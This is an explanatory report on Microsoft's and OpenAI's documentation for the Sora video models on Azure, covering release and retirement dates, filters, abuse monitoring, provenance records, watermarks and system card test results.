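# Microsoft's Transparency Documentation for Sora Video Generation in Azure OpenAI

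## Which Microsoft documents cover Sora

Sora is an OpenAI model that generates short video clips from written descriptions. OpenAI first showed it in February 2024, and a successor, Sora 2, followed on 30 September 2025. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) describes the newer model as more realistic and more controllable than earlier systems, with dialogue and sound effects in time with the picture.

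Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to businesses through Azure OpenAI, a service on its Azure cloud. It added Sora in May 2025 and Sora 2 that October, both as previews, its label for products not yet in general release. Customers find and deploy the models in Microsoft Foundry, a platform that was called Azure AI Foundry in 2025. The documents use both names, sometimes on the same page.

OpenAI supplies the model and Microsoft runs it. Microsoft's Foundry page for the newer model, *sora-2*, lists OpenAI as the publisher and Azure as the host, and customers buy access under a single Azure licence. Microsoft also filters prompts and outputs, monitors for misuse and sets terms of use. The customer builds the application, decides who may write prompts and whether a person reviews each clip before release, and works out which laws apply. An advertising agency whose staff write every prompt faces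 different risks from one that lets the public write them, even though both use the same model.

### The general Transparency Note

Microsoft publishes Transparency Notes to tell customers how an AI service works, what it is for, and what its limits and risks are. Microsoft reasons that an AI system includes the people who use it, the people it affects and the setting in which it runs, so customers need to understand more than the technology. Customers can consult the notes while they build a system, or share them with the people who will use it. Microsoft sets out obligations in other documents, such as the code of conduct for its AI services.

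One general note covers Azure OpenAI. It opens with a short description of the service and a table of models, then divides into tabs by type of model. The long text tab contains a glossary, a list of capabilities, intended uses, limitations and advice on testing. It also has separate passages on particular products, such as the reasoning models and Computer Use, a model that operates a screen, keyboard and mouse.

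By April 2026, Microsoft had offered Sora for eleven months, but the table had no row for Sora and no column for video. Its seventeen rows ran from GPT-3 to Computer Use, and its three columns were text and code, vision, and audio and speech. The note's one-sentence description of the service also omits video, mentioning only models that generate "natural language, code, and images."

Microsoft probably didn't leave video out on purpose, as the table's coverage of image and video models seems to be out of date. The only image generator in the table is GPT-image-1, but Microsoft's release log for Azure OpenAI lists two later ones, GPT-image-1-mini from October 2025 and GPT-image-1.5 from December. Other parts of the note were still being edited in spring 2026, since it includes a warning about GPT-5.4, a model first released that March.

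The table and the text tab do not show whether the image tab discusses video, so anyone assessing Sora would need to read that tab before drawing conclusions about the whole note. Searches turn up no separate Transparency Note on Sora.

The general note's statements about the service as a whole apply to Sora by their own wording. Microsoft writes that it integrates "the OpenAI models" with its guardrails (its current name for content filters) and with abuse detection, and Sora is one of OpenAI's models. The advice to have people review outputs before publication also applies. Statements about another named model do not directly cover Sora. For instance, the note warns that a user could have GPT-image-1 depict a political leader in a violent or sexual act. Readers can easily infer the same danger in video, but a customer's risk assessment should not cite that inference as Microsoft's statement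 about Sora.

### The pages that name Sora

Microsoft's statements about Sora itself are spread over several kinds of page, each written for a different purpose:

- The video generation page in the Azure documentation is a technical reference for developers. In June 2026 Microsoft used it to describe Sora 2, its programming interface and, briefly, its safeguards.
- The model catalogue entries in Foundry help a customer choose what to deploy. Sora and Sora 2 each have one.
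- The launch posts announce and promote. There are two for the first model, malpande (2025), in *Unlock new dimensions of creativity*, and Gokal (2025), in *Go from prompt to playback with Sora from Azure OpenAI*, and one for Sora 2, in which Microsoft also gave the price: ten US cents per second of video.
- The release log lists new models and features month by month.
- The retirement schedule gives the date on which each model version stops working.

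OpenAI's own account of the risks is in its system cards, among them OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*.

These pages don't carry equal weight. A launch post is advertising from a particular date, and Microsoft has little reason to revise it once the product changes. Customers build against the reference page and the schedule, which Microsoft does revise, so a sentence that a customer relied on one month may be gone the next. Anyone citing these pages in an assessment should record the date and keep a copy.

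### Releases, May to October 2025

The post by malpande, a Microsoft employee, dated 19 May 2025, announces Sora in public preview. The model's full name was Sora (2025-05-02), and at first it accepted only text. One customer commented under the post that Sora would have been extremely helpful to their company if it could turn images into video.

According to Microsoft's release log, image input was added in August, letting customers supply an image and choose the frame of the clip in which it should appear. In September Microsoft added video input, so the model could take a short clip and generate a longer one that incorporated it. On 15 October, about two weeks after OpenAI launched Sora 2, Microsoft announced the model in public preview.

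The release log omits that last step. Its October 2025 section covers telephone connections, a transcription model, a small image model and a filter for personal data, but not Sora 2. A customer who followed only the log would have concluded that Sora last changed in September.

Not everyone could get access during the public preview, either. In a training exercise, Microsoft warned learners that it restricts access to video models and that they might have to register their subscription first. Registration was not always enough. In February 2026, four months after the launch, Жакенулы (2026) complained on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, in *Sora 2 Not Available in Azure AI Foundry Model List*, of still seeing only the first Sora after completing the approval process and trying several Azure regions.

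### The first model's retirement

By then the first model was two weeks from retirement, which Foundry's portal, the website where customers manage their deployments, listed as 28 February 2026. Two days before that date, Hughes (2026), a customer building a tool for short recruitment videos, asked Microsoft for help in *Azure OpenAI Sora (model sora v2025-05-02) retiring Feb 28, 2026*. Hughes had set the deployment to upgrade itself as soon as a newer default version appeared, but none had. Sora 2 was not in the catalogue for that account, even after Hughes created a new resource in Sweden. The service also accepted requests and reported the videos as finished, but returned an error on attempts to download them through the programming interface.

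A moderator, Anshika Varshney, replied within three hours that none of this was the customer's mistake. Microsoft controlled access to Sora 2 by account and region, so some subscriptions would not yet see it. The automatic upgrade had no effect unless Microsoft had published a successor, and Microsoft could not extend existing deployments of a retired preview model. Varshney offered Hughes no way to keep the tool working. Varshney also attributed the download error to the coming retirement, which is plausible but seems like a guess, since the model was not due to retire for another two days.

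### The dispute over Sora 2

Less than a month later, on 24 March, Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that OpenAI would close the Sora app, website and programming interface. It also reported that Sora had been using a great deal of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it. OpenAI later gave the dates in *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The app and website closed on 26 April 2026, and the programming interface was to follow on 24 September.

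Microsoft runs its own copy of the model, so it did not automatically have to follow OpenAI's dates. In *Azure AI Foundry Sora 2 retirement date feels too early*, a customer named Alex (2026) recalled that Microsoft's Azure account had promised on social media in March to support Sora 2 in Foundry for six more months. But on 5 May the portal showed a warning that Alex's deployment would stop working on 2 June. Alex asked Microsoft to keep the service running until 24 September, to match OpenAI, and pointed out that Foundry hosted no other video generation model.

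Some customers could not easily leave the platform either. The same complaint appeared on OpenAI's developer forum in a post titled *Azure OpenAI is prematurely cutting off support for Sora 2 too early*, which gave the date as 6 June. The writer was from a start-up that could not afford OpenAI's own service and whose Microsoft credits covered only Azure.

On 18 May a moderator, Manas Mohanty, told Alex that a newer version might replace the one about to retire, as usually happened. After checking, Mohanty added, "Product group is already working on it." The site labels both Mohanty and Varshney as external staff, and neither promised a date.

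Microsoft did move the date, in steps. On 26 May an anonymous web page that tracks retirements over the coming thirty days, *Azure AI Foundry · 未来 30 天模型退役监控* (2026), had Sora 2 down for 23 June, with a newer version of the same model as its replacement. By 9 June Microsoft's retirement schedule held two entries:

| Version of Sora 2 | Retirement date | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 2025-10-06 | 15 July 2026 | Sora 2 (2025-12-08) |
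| 2025-12-08 | 15 September 2026 | none |

Customers who switched versions in time gained fifteen weeks over the original end date, which was most of what Alex had asked for. The new end date fell nine days before OpenAI's and came close to the six months promised in March. It was also in tension with Varshney's statement to Hughes in February that Microsoft could not extend a retiring preview model. Strictly speaking, Microsoft had not revived a retired deployment, but it had postponed a published retirement date at least twice, and a customer who took the February answer as general policy would have been misled.

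Microsoft also offered Sora 2 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office software, to organisations in an early-access programme called Frontier. In a separate notice from the same month, reposted by PUPUWEB (2026), Microsoft announced that it would retire that feature in the second half of June. This notice is easy to confuse with the Azure one, but the Azure service was a different product with its own schedule.

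### Whether the service still runs

The Azure service most likely ended on or about 15 September 2026, though no notice from Microsoft confirming the shutdown has surfaced. On 6 December, KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Foundry Retires 29 Models by 31 January 2027* listed every model that Microsoft's live schedule showed as retiring between 7 December and the end of January. Sora 2 was not on the list, but would have been if Microsoft had postponed its retirement by another three or four months. The list does not cover later dates, so it cannot rule out a longer postponement.

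Sora's status at OpenAI is clearer. OpenAI states in a banner on its Sora 2 announcement that the product is no longer available. In October, The Information reported in *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* that OpenAI had dropped both the app and the model but had a plan to bring Sora back.

The only evidence in the other direction is the Foundry catalogue, which still listed Sora 2 on 25 November 2026 and gave its lifecycle stage as "Preview". But the listed version was 2025-10-06, which was due to retire in July, and Microsoft has left an old entry up before. The first Sora's entry was still up in May 2026, almost three months after that model's retirement date, and still described image input as "coming soon" nine months after Microsoft had added it. A catalogue entry is therefore evidence of little more than what Microsoft once offered and how it described the product.

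Customers with a deployment are better off checking the portal for its retirement date. In March, Lu (2026) asked which of two conflicting retirement dates for GPT-5 was official, and Mohanty answered that the latest date normally appears on the portal's deployment tab.

Alex's other complaint, that Foundry had no second video model, no longer applies. On 5 November, Microsoft announced in *Building the next generation of multimodal AI experiences with fal* that it was adding video models from the Kling, LTX and MiniMax families in public preview, through a partnership with fal, which hosts generative media models.

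## Reading the stated risks, limits and filters

On its 2025 documentation page for the first Sora, Microsoft covered the model's weaknesses in one sentence. It said the model might have trouble with complex physics, cause and effect, telling left from right, and events that have to happen at a precise moment, such as a camera movement. Its example for cause and effect was that a cookie may have no bite mark after someone takes a bite.

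An advertising agency can usually spot such mistakes and generate the clip again. The same mistakes are more serious in instructional videos. Microsoft's catalogue entry suggested onboarding videos as one use for the first Sora, and a clip on how to shut down a machine could cause harm if it showed a worker reaching for the wrong lever. Microsoft described the kinds of mistakes to look for but gave no error rates.

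Sora clips could run from 1 to 20 seconds, in nine frame sizes from 480×480 to 1920×1080 (1080p). A customer could run two jobs at once and request several variants of a clip in one job, though not at 1080p. Microsoft kept each job available for 24 hours, after which the customer had to generate the video again.

### War-like footage

For safety, Microsoft listed content filtering, abuse monitoring, blocking of sensitive content and safety classifiers, without describing any of them. It also said that Sora would not generate acts of violence but could generate "adjacent content, such as realistic war-like footage."

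This matters for false news footage, because a convincing fake seldom needs to show an act of violence. It can show tanks on a road, smoke over apartment blocks or a crowd running from something out of frame. The person who posts the clip adds the place and date in a caption, outside Azure, where Microsoft's filters cannot check it.

The filters grade violence largely by how graphic it is. For still images, Microsoft sorts content into four levels of severity (safe, low, medium and high) and blocks the top two by default. Damage to objects counts as safe, weapons on display or in use as low, and weapons in use against a target as medium. Microsoft publishes no such scale for video. If it graded Sora's frames the same way, the filters would allow soldiers firing at something off screen but block soldiers shooting a visible person, which is close to the distinction Microsoft made in its sentence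 about war-like footage.

A customer could tighten the setting to also block low-severity violence, which would probably stop most clips showing weapons. Clips of ruined buildings would still get through, because Microsoft does not filter content graded as safe and customers cannot change that. The customer would have to rely on its own controls, chiefly deciding who may write prompts and having someone watch each clip before release.

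### Restrictions on Sora 2

The documentation page for the newer model, Microsoft's *Video generation with Sora 2 (preview)*, has no sentence about war. In June 2026 it listed four restrictions instead:

- Output must be suitable for viewers under 18.
- The service rejects copyrighted characters and copyrighted music.
- It does not generate real people, including public figures.
- It rejects input images that show human faces.

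Microsoft seems to have taken these rules from OpenAI. They match, word for word, the OpenAI documentation that a user quoted in *Sora 2 Pro Moderation Block*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Microsoft also repeated OpenAI's promise of a future setting to lift the under-18 rule. That promise was still in Microsoft's documentation eight months after launch, when the model had about three months left on Azure.

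The under-18 rule is stricter than Azure's default filter. On Microsoft's scale for images, "racy display" and nudity in artwork rate as low severity, so the default setting allows them. Something else must enforce the rule, but Microsoft doesn't explain what.

The rule about faces covers only images, which would matter if customers could upload video of real people. Microsoft's page is inconsistent about whether they can. The list of capabilities limits video input to generated video, but the quickstart, a set of sample programs for beginners, mentions extending or modifying "existing video footage." The limit probably applies to Sora 2, since the parameter table includes fields for a reference image and the ID of an earlier Sora clip, but not for an uploaded video.

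Elsewhere on the page, Microsoft makes the much broader claim that Sora 2 "blocks all IP and photorealistic content." Taken literally, this conflicts with Microsoft's advertising. Microsoft promised "realistic video generation" in the launch post and "lifelike results" in the catalogue entry.

The two seem hard to reconcile even if "realistic" refers only to motion. That reading is possible, since Microsoft mentions physics in both places and a cartoon ball can bounce realistically. But the launch post also offers cinematic movie trailers and studio shots, and the documentation page suggests that customers "bring a product photo to life," which few retailers would want to do if the result had to look like a drawing.

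Microsoft more likely meant photorealistic likenesses of real people. In a post for developers about the Sora preview, Microsoft ruled out "photorealistic biometric reenactment," which presumably means recreating a real person's face or body. For OpenAI's image model, Microsoft's *gpt-image-1* describes a block on photorealistic images of people on a blocklist. "All IP" is also too broad, because a company's own logo is intellectual property and the launch post invites marketers to make branded material. A risk assessment should rest on the four specific restrictions and the customer's own tests of them.

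### One request from prompt to clip

Suppose an agency wants an eight-second vertical clip of a running shoe landing in a puddle. At the launch price of $0.10 a second, it costs 80 cents. The request goes through five steps:

1. The agency's application sends the prompt, with the size set to 720×1280 and the length to 8 seconds. It can attach a reference image for the first frame, which must have exactly the same dimensions.
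2. The input filter screens the text and any image. If it finds content above the severity threshold, the agency gets no video.
3. The job joins a queue and the model generates the clip, usually within one to five minutes. Meanwhile the application keeps asking for the job's status.
4. The output filter analyses the frames and the audio. An innocent prompt can still produce a harmful clip, so the check on the prompt is not enough.
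5. The job ends as "completed", and the application downloads the video file, or as "failed".

A job can fail because the filters blocked something or because the service broke down. Microsoft tells developers to check the `failure_reason` field for the cause. An application that automatically retries every failed job without checking it will keep resubmitting blocked prompts, which could look like deliberate misuse.

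Microsoft doesn't say in the launch post or on the documentation page whether the agency pays the 80 cents when the output filter blocks a finished clip. It also doesn't say whether the filter examines every frame or only a sample. If it examines only a sample, it could miss an image that appears for a fraction of a second.

### Conflicting sizes and lengths

A developer who copied the first sample program on the Sora 2 page would have asked for a clip that the model did not support, according to the parameter table further down. The page gives five different accounts of what a customer may request:

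| Part of the Sora 2 page | Frame sizes | Length in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter table | 720×1280, 1280×720 | 4, 8 or 12 |
| Sample program with a text prompt | 480×480 | 5 |
| Sample programs with an image or video | 1920×1080 | 10 |
| Advice on errors | five sizes, without 720×1280 | not given |
| List of limitations | nine sizes, up to 1920×1080 | 1 to 20 |

The parameter table is the source to trust on video sizes. The launch post's price list has the same two sizes and no others, while the advice on errors omits the table's default size.

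Most of the rest appears to be left over from the first Sora. The list of limitations repeats that model's sizes and lengths exactly. The creation time in the quickstart's sample response converts to 28 May 2025, nine days after the first Sora's launch on Azure and four months before OpenAI released Sora 2.

The quickstart may not have worked at all. Valero (2026), in *Azure OpenAI Video API rejects all sora-2 deployments*, reported that the address used in the quickstart's sample programs rejected every Sora 2 deployment and accepted only the first Sora, which Microsoft had already retired. Valero is listed as a Microsoft employee in the post's author profile, though the post turns up only on a mirror of Microsoft's question-and-answer site. The later samples on the quickstart page use a different interface and follow the parameter table.

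The sentence about the model's weaknesses with physics, cookies, and left and right is also the same on both pages, apart from the model's name, even though the Sora 2 page advertises "enhanced realism, physics, and temporal consistency." Microsoft may have found the same weaknesses in the newer model, or it may just have copied the sentence. Customers can't tell which, so in their risk assessment they should treat the sentence as a list of things to test.

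### What the filters cover and who can change them

Azure's main filters are classifiers for four kinds of harm: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. By default, they block medium- and high-severity content in both prompts and outputs, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*. Optional classifiers make other yes-or-no checks, such as whether a prompt is a jailbreak (an attempt to bypass a model's safety rules).

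Microsoft applies this system to every model it sells directly through Azure, except audio models such as Whisper, so the system covers Sora. Microsoft lists its default settings in separate tables for text, vision, image generation and audio, but has no table for video, so it is less clear which settings apply to Sora.

The image generation table is the closest match. Besides the four harms, it lists checks on prompts for public figures, for characters from art and film studios, for profanity and for deceptive images of political candidates. The first two resemble rules on the Sora 2 page. Microsoft doesn't state whether the check for political candidates applied to Sora, so a customer using Sora near an election would want written confirmation.

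Language coverage is another weakness of the text filters. Microsoft trained and tested them on English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. For Sora, it recommended prompts in English or any other language in Latin script, which includes Polish, Turkish and Vietnamese. In those languages, the model may follow a prompt well while the filter misclassifies it, so a customer with Polish-speaking users should test the filter in Polish.

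Microsoft writes that all its default safety policies are configurable. That can't include Sora 2's under-18 rule, because its setting did not yet exist. The other three restrictions have no setting either, so customers could adjust Azure's filters but apparently not the rules specific to the model.

Besides registering for access to the preview, customers needed Microsoft's approval to change how it monitored them for abuse.

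### Abuse monitoring

Abuse monitoring looks for patterns across a customer's use, while filters check individual prompts and clips. According to Microsoft, classifiers first detect harmful language or images, and algorithms then assess factors such as their frequency and severity. Authorised Microsoft employees may review what the system flags. Microsoft usually lets the customer explain or fix the problem, but it can suspend or end access if the abuse is severe or recurring.

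In an application open to the public, a few abusive users could therefore cause the whole company to lose access. To find them in time, the company needs its own record of who wrote each prompt. Monitoring offers less protection against false news footage, because a steady run of war scenes, each rated low severity, might not stand out.

Some customers will worry more about the reviewers. A film studio may not want outsiders to read prompts based on an unreleased script. Microsoft's privacy documentation from May 2026 describes the company's analysis of prompts and outputs as covering "text and image" and doesn't mention video, so the studio could not have learned from it whether Microsoft's staff might watch its clips. Only managed customers, Microsoft's term for those with a Microsoft account team, can apply to modify the monitoring.

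### Risks that carry over from the general note

The general Transparency Note lists more risks than any of Microsoft's pages about Sora, with examples from text and still images. Some of these risks apply to video with little change. Microsoft warns that the prompt "Fatherless children" might produce images of Black children only, and traces such stereotypes to biases in publicly available training data. A video model trained on similar material would probably have the same problem. Sora 2 also generated speech, so a stereotype could show up in a character's accent as well as their appearance.

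Microsoft's example of accidental offence is a harmless request for the New York skyline with clouds and airplanes, which yields a picture that reminds people of 9/11. The problem may be worse in video, because the model has to make the plane move, possibly towards a building.

The analogy is less straightforward for disinformation. Sora 2's ban on real people, if it worked, would block the fake political leader in Microsoft's warning about GPT-image-1, but not invented events with invented people. Microsoft's page for the first Sora contained no ban on real people.

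Microsoft also describes a harm that filters can cause. If a filter treats the word "gay" as offensive, it blocks legitimate images of gay people. This becomes more likely when a customer chooses the strictest setting to reduce the other risks.

Microsoft's advice that people review outputs before publication is practical for short clips. If the limit of two jobs at a time applied to Sora 2, and each job took one to five minutes, a customer could make 24 to 120 clips an hour. At eight seconds each, that is 3 to 16 minutes of video, which one employee could watch in full with the sound on.

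### Blank fields in the catalogue

Microsoft's *sora*, the catalogue entry for the first Sora, has headings for safety evaluations, known limitations and out-of-scope uses. The sentence "The provider has not supplied this information." appears under each heading. The entry lists OpenAI as the provider.

The blank under known limitations is misleading, because Microsoft had listed several on its documentation page in 2025. Microsoft did not add them when it last updated the entry in March 2026, after the model's retirement date. OpenAI publishes its test results in system cards, so the blank under safety evaluations doesn't mean the model was untested.

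Like the Sora entry, the GPT-image-1 entry leaves safety evaluations and known limitations blank, but its field for safety techniques lists specific blocks, such as one on input images with photorealistic depictions of minors. In the same field for Sora, Microsoft mentioned built-in safety, provenance and "commercially safe content," a phrase it did not define. The Sora 2 entry has no fields for safety or limitations.

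## Checking where a video came from

Once someone posts a clip outside Azure, viewers need a way to tell that a model made it. One way is Content Credentials, a signed record of origin attached to the file. It follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. According to Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, the company built the first prototype in 2019 and co-founded C2PA in 2021.

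### How Content Credentials work

Take the agency's eight-second clip of a running shoe, and suppose that the service signs it. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) describes the parts of the record, which fit together like this:

1. The signing software writes statements about the file, which C2PA calls assertions. For a new AI-generated clip they include the time of creation (`when`), the tool that made it (`softwareAgent`) and a code for the type of source (`digitalSourceType`). One of the codes means that a trained model made the whole clip.
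2. The software computes a hash from the clip, a short string that comes out differently if the content changes. Adding the hash to the record ties the record to that one file.
3. The software lists the assertions in a "claim" and signs the claim with a private key. A certificate identifies the owner of the key.
4. It packs all this into a manifest, which it embeds in the video file or stores separately.

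*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), explains that a checking tool looks for a signed manifest and makes sure that the signer has a valid certificate on a list of trusted signers. The tool then computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the manifest.

| What the tool finds | What a viewer can conclude |
|---|---|
| Trusted signature, matching hash | The file is unchanged since signing, and the signer made these statements about it |
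| Signature from someone not on the list | The statements are only as good as an unknown signer's word |
| Manifest present, hash does not match | The file changed after signing |
| No manifest | Nothing about the file's origin |

Even a valid record is not evidence that the events in a video happened. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) distinguishes provenance, the history of a file, from authenticity, which includes whether the content truthfully represents real events. A signer can put a false statement in a manifest without invalidating the signature, so viewers have to decide whether they trust the signer. This is less of a problem for AI-generated clips, since a company has little reason to falsely label real footage as its own model's output.

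A mismatched hash doesn't prove bad intent either. If the agency adds its logo with ordinary editing software, the clip will no longer match its record. Software that supports C2PA can write a new manifest that refers to the earlier version.

The standard also lets a tool record the prompt and any reference images, so a film studio that wants to keep its prompts private should check the manifest before releasing a clip.

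### Missing and misleading records

A missing record doesn't show whether a video is real or AI-generated. C2PA describes adoption of its standard as "opt-in", so many cameras and video generators never create a record. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file strip out existing records. If a clip of tanks on a road has no record, it could be real footage from a phone, the output of a model that doesn't sign its videos, or a signed Sora clip that lost its record when it was uploaded to a social network.

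In 2025, Young and colleagues at Microsoft studied how far other methods can make up for this. They worked through what a checking tool might find if a company combined a manifest, a watermark hidden in the picture or sound, and a fingerprint, which is an approximate hash that a tool can look up in a database. They analyzed possible cases and did not test Sora or any other product. Of the 60 combinations of results they identified, only 20 gave high confidence in a file's origin.

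In each of those 20, either the file still has its valid manifest, or the manifest is gone but the watermark leads to a stored copy whose hash still matches the video. The stored copy would help if someone deleted the manifest without changing the video. It would help much less with a clip that a platform has recompressed, because the hash would no longer match. Investigators could still use the watermark as a clue, but the researchers advise against showing the public such weak results without clearly marking them.

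The researchers also describe attacks that make a checking tool's results misleading. Someone could strip the record from an AI-generated image and sign the image again with a certificate stolen from a camera, to make it look like a photograph. It is easier to make a real photograph look AI-generated. An attacker makes a trivial edit to the photograph with an AI tool, which correctly records that AI changed the image. If a website reduces this record to "AI-generated", it discredits a real picture. The researchers recommend that checking tools show which part of an image changed.

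### What Microsoft promised for Sora

Microsoft's clearest statement on provenance is in the May 2025 launch post, where malpande wrote that the models were designed with provenance in mind, "including features like C2PA integration." This statement covers both Sora and GPT-image-1. malpande did not explain whether every Sora file would get a manifest or who would sign it.

Microsoft's documentation page on Content Credentials in Azure OpenAI, where those details would naturally belong, covers only still images. Microsoft promises there that all AI-generated images from the service include Content Credentials, with no setup by customers. The certificate traces back to Azure OpenAI, and C2PA's public Verify website shows "Microsoft Corporation" as the issuer. The 2026 version of the page lists one `softwareAgent` value for the DALL-E models and another for the GPT-image-1 series, so Microsoft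 had updated the page for a model that came out about a month before Sora but had not added Sora.

Microsoft promised even less for Sora 2. Its launch post, catalogue entry and documentation page don't mention C2PA, Content Credentials or watermarks. For the finished MP4 file, the documentation page gives only download instructions.

Microsoft documents signed MP4 files for another Azure product, its talking avatars (synthetic presenters that read out a customer's text), but nothing comparable exists for Sora. The file format was therefore not the obstacle. In *Content credentials*, Microsoft states that it attaches a manifest to each applicable video, naming the avatar service. It adds that only MP4 files from batch jobs qualified and that customers had to email Microsoft to verify a video.

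No Microsoft page found so far states whether Azure signed Sora files, or with whose certificate. If it did, Microsoft was probably the signer, as it is for images. Customers who kept their clips can check by opening one in the Verify tool. They need the original download, since an edited or reposted copy may have lost its manifest. They can't download it again from Azure because jobs expired after 24 hours. Finding a manifest in one clip would not prove that Azure signed every clip, or that both Sora models worked the same way.

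The gap could have legal consequences. The EU's AI Act, which Young and colleagues list among the laws with rules on provenance, requires providers of generative AI to give synthetic video a machine-readable mark, as far as is technically feasible. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher. Young and colleagues gave August 2026 as the date the rule would take effect, a few weeks before Sora 2's last scheduled day on Azure. A customer selling its own video generator built on Sora would have needed a written answer from Microsoft about signing.

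### The catalogue's claim about bias

In its catalogue entry for the first Sora, Microsoft mentions provenance as a safety measure and says this ensures "the data used is accurate and free from bias," but Content Credentials cannot ensure that. The basic record for a generated clip contains a time, a tool, a source type and a hash, none of which describes the training data. A tool can add the model's name and type, and C2PA also covers references to training data, but naming a dataset doesn't show that it is accurate or unbiased.

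If Sora showed the same bias as in Microsoft's "Fatherless children" example, every stereotyped clip could still carry a valid manifest correctly identifying it as AI-generated.

Microsoft may have meant the data in the manifest, but the claim would still be wrong, because a signature protects a statement from later changes whether or not it was true. Customers should leave the sentence out of their risk assessments.

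### Visible watermarks

Microsoft's launch post for Sora 2 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, *Available today* (tannerbriggs, 2025), promised a visible "AI-generated" watermark over each video. But Microsoft's *Add watermarks to content generated or altered by using AI*, which covers its office software more generally, says that AI-generated videos get a watermark only if an administrator turns the setting on. It doesn't explain how that setting relates to the promise for Sora 2.

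The same page is inconsistent about metadata. Microsoft first writes that it adds information to the metadata of AI-generated video regardless of the setting, but then says in a note that it so far does this only for images.

Microsoft did not promise a visible watermark on videos made through Azure, and there probably wasn't one. In *How to remove Sora 2 watermark?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reported seeing no noticeable watermark in a few clips made through OpenAI's API, and another agreed. Azure's API for Sora 2 followed the same design. This is weak evidence because it concerns a different company's service, but an advertising customer would also have had little use for clips with a mark across them.

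OpenAI weakened its claim about visible watermarks in its own app over time. In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), published the day Sora 2 came out, OpenAI wrote that all outputs carried a visible watermark "at launch." By March 2026, it had changed this to "many outputs" in *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). In both documents, OpenAI also promised C2PA metadata in every Sora video and mentioned internal search tools that could trace a video back to Sora. It did not explain whether those tools could find clips generated on Azure.

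Visible marks mainly help honest users. Young and colleagues write that even novices can easily remove the marks, and cite press coverage of the Sora 2 watermark removers that spread online in October 2025. People can also put a forged mark on real footage. An agency that wants its audience to know a clip is AI-generated can still add its own label, and on Azure it probably had to.

### Checks on OpenAI's app

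Outside checks of Sora's labels show how a promise about provenance can fail in practice. These checks covered OpenAI's app and website, so they do not show what Azure did.

A user of the forum LessWrong tested OpenAI's claim that all Sora videos embed C2PA metadata, and reported the results in *OpenAI Does Not Appear to be Applying Watermarks Honestly*. The user downloaded Sora 2 videos from the website on a Windows computer and checked them with the Verify tool and C2PA's command-line program. Neither found any metadata in videos with a visible watermark. A video downloaded without the watermark, an option for subscribers who paid $200 a month, did contain the metadata.

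The post's author didn't say how many videos were tested and said they weren't an expert in cryptography. But two tools gave the same result, and the metadata in the other video shows that the method could detect a record when one was there. The manifest may be missing because OpenAI added the visible watermark after signing and lost the manifest when it saved the video again. In the comments, the author agreed with a reader that C2PA metadata isn't a watermark, but pointed out that OpenAI had promised to include the metadata in all videos.

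No correction from OpenAI has surfaced. In December 2025 the company told WBUR (2025), a Boston radio station, that downloaded Sora videos had both visible watermarks and C2PA metadata, the combination that the LessWrong user had failed to find. OpenAI may have fixed the problem by then, or it may have repeated its policy without checking the files.

*Sora is showing us how broken deepfake detection is*, Weatherbed's October 2025 article for The Verge, covers what happens after people share the videos. Weatherbed wrote that every Sora clip contained C2PA information but didn't describe a test of the files, so the article does little to counter the LessWrong result. Its main evidence is that Weatherbed had seen Sora videos reposted on X, Instagram and TikTok, none of them labeled as AI-generated.

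One of the article's examples is a TikTok video, styled as security camera footage, of a man catching a baby falling from an apartment window. It had almost two million views and what appeared to be a blurred-out Sora watermark. TikTok showed no AI label, and thousands of commenters asked whether the footage was real.

These are one journalist's unsystematic observations, so they can't show how often the platforms failed. They also don't show whether the platforms ignored the records or the uploaders had already removed them. Either way, viewers who wanted to check a video had to save it and upload it to a verification website, or install a browser extension.

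## Comparing Microsoft's account with OpenAI's system cards

Microsoft published no test results for Sora, so customers who want figures have to get them from OpenAI. OpenAI issued a system card with each model, describing the risks it found, the tests it ran and the safeguards it added before release.

### Tests of the first Sora

OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) came out on 9 December 2024, five months before Microsoft offered the model. OpenAI had asked outside testers in nine countries to try to make Sora produce harmful output, a practice called red teaming. Between September and December, the testers tested more than 15,000 generations while OpenAI was still changing the safeguards. Earlier that year, testers had used a version without production safeguards.

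Testers found that some prompts got sexual content past the filters until OpenAI added further checks, and that Sora's editing tools could turn harmless uploads into prohibited material. OpenAI responded by adjusting its prompt filters, lists of blocked words and classifier thresholds. It doesn't give failure rates from before and after these changes, so readers can't tell how well they worked.

The card does give some results for the finished filters, which OpenAI tested on about 200 samples that broke its rules on nudity and suggestive content. Checks on the input stopped 97.25% of them, and the whole system, including checks on the output, stopped 97.59%. About five samples got through, and the output checks stopped only about one more than the input checks alone. With so few samples, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 6%. OpenAI doesn't say how often the same filters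 blocked legitimate videos.

OpenAI's Sora system card reports both recall and precision for its filter on deceptive election content. In a test on about 500 synthetic prompts, the filter caught 98.23% of the prompts it should have caught (recall), and 88.80% of the prompts it flagged deserved the flag (precision), so roughly one flag in nine was a mistake. People who set out to deceive voters may write differently from the synthetic prompts.

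OpenAI also reports that its output filters did not check every frame, while Microsoft does not say whether its filters do. OpenAI's election filter scanned one frame per second and its child-safety classifiers scanned two per second, or 8 and 16 frames of an eight-second clip.

### The under-18 classifier

OpenAI built a classifier to recognise people under 18, because it rejected uploaded images of real-looking children but allowed cartoons and sketches of them. It tested the classifier on 4,974 images:

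| Type of image | Images | Flagged as a child | Accuracy worked out from the counts | Accuracy OpenAI printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic children | 1,589 | 1,555 | 97.86% | 97.86% |
| Realistic adults | 1,370 | 36 | 97.37% | 99.28% |
| Fictitious adults | 965 | 7 | 99.27% | 97.37% |
| Fictitious children | 1,050 | 323 | 69.24% | 69.24% |

The classifier identified 1,555 of the 1,589 images of realistic children and missed 34, a recall of 97.86%. It flagged 1,921 images in all, so its precision was 80.95%.

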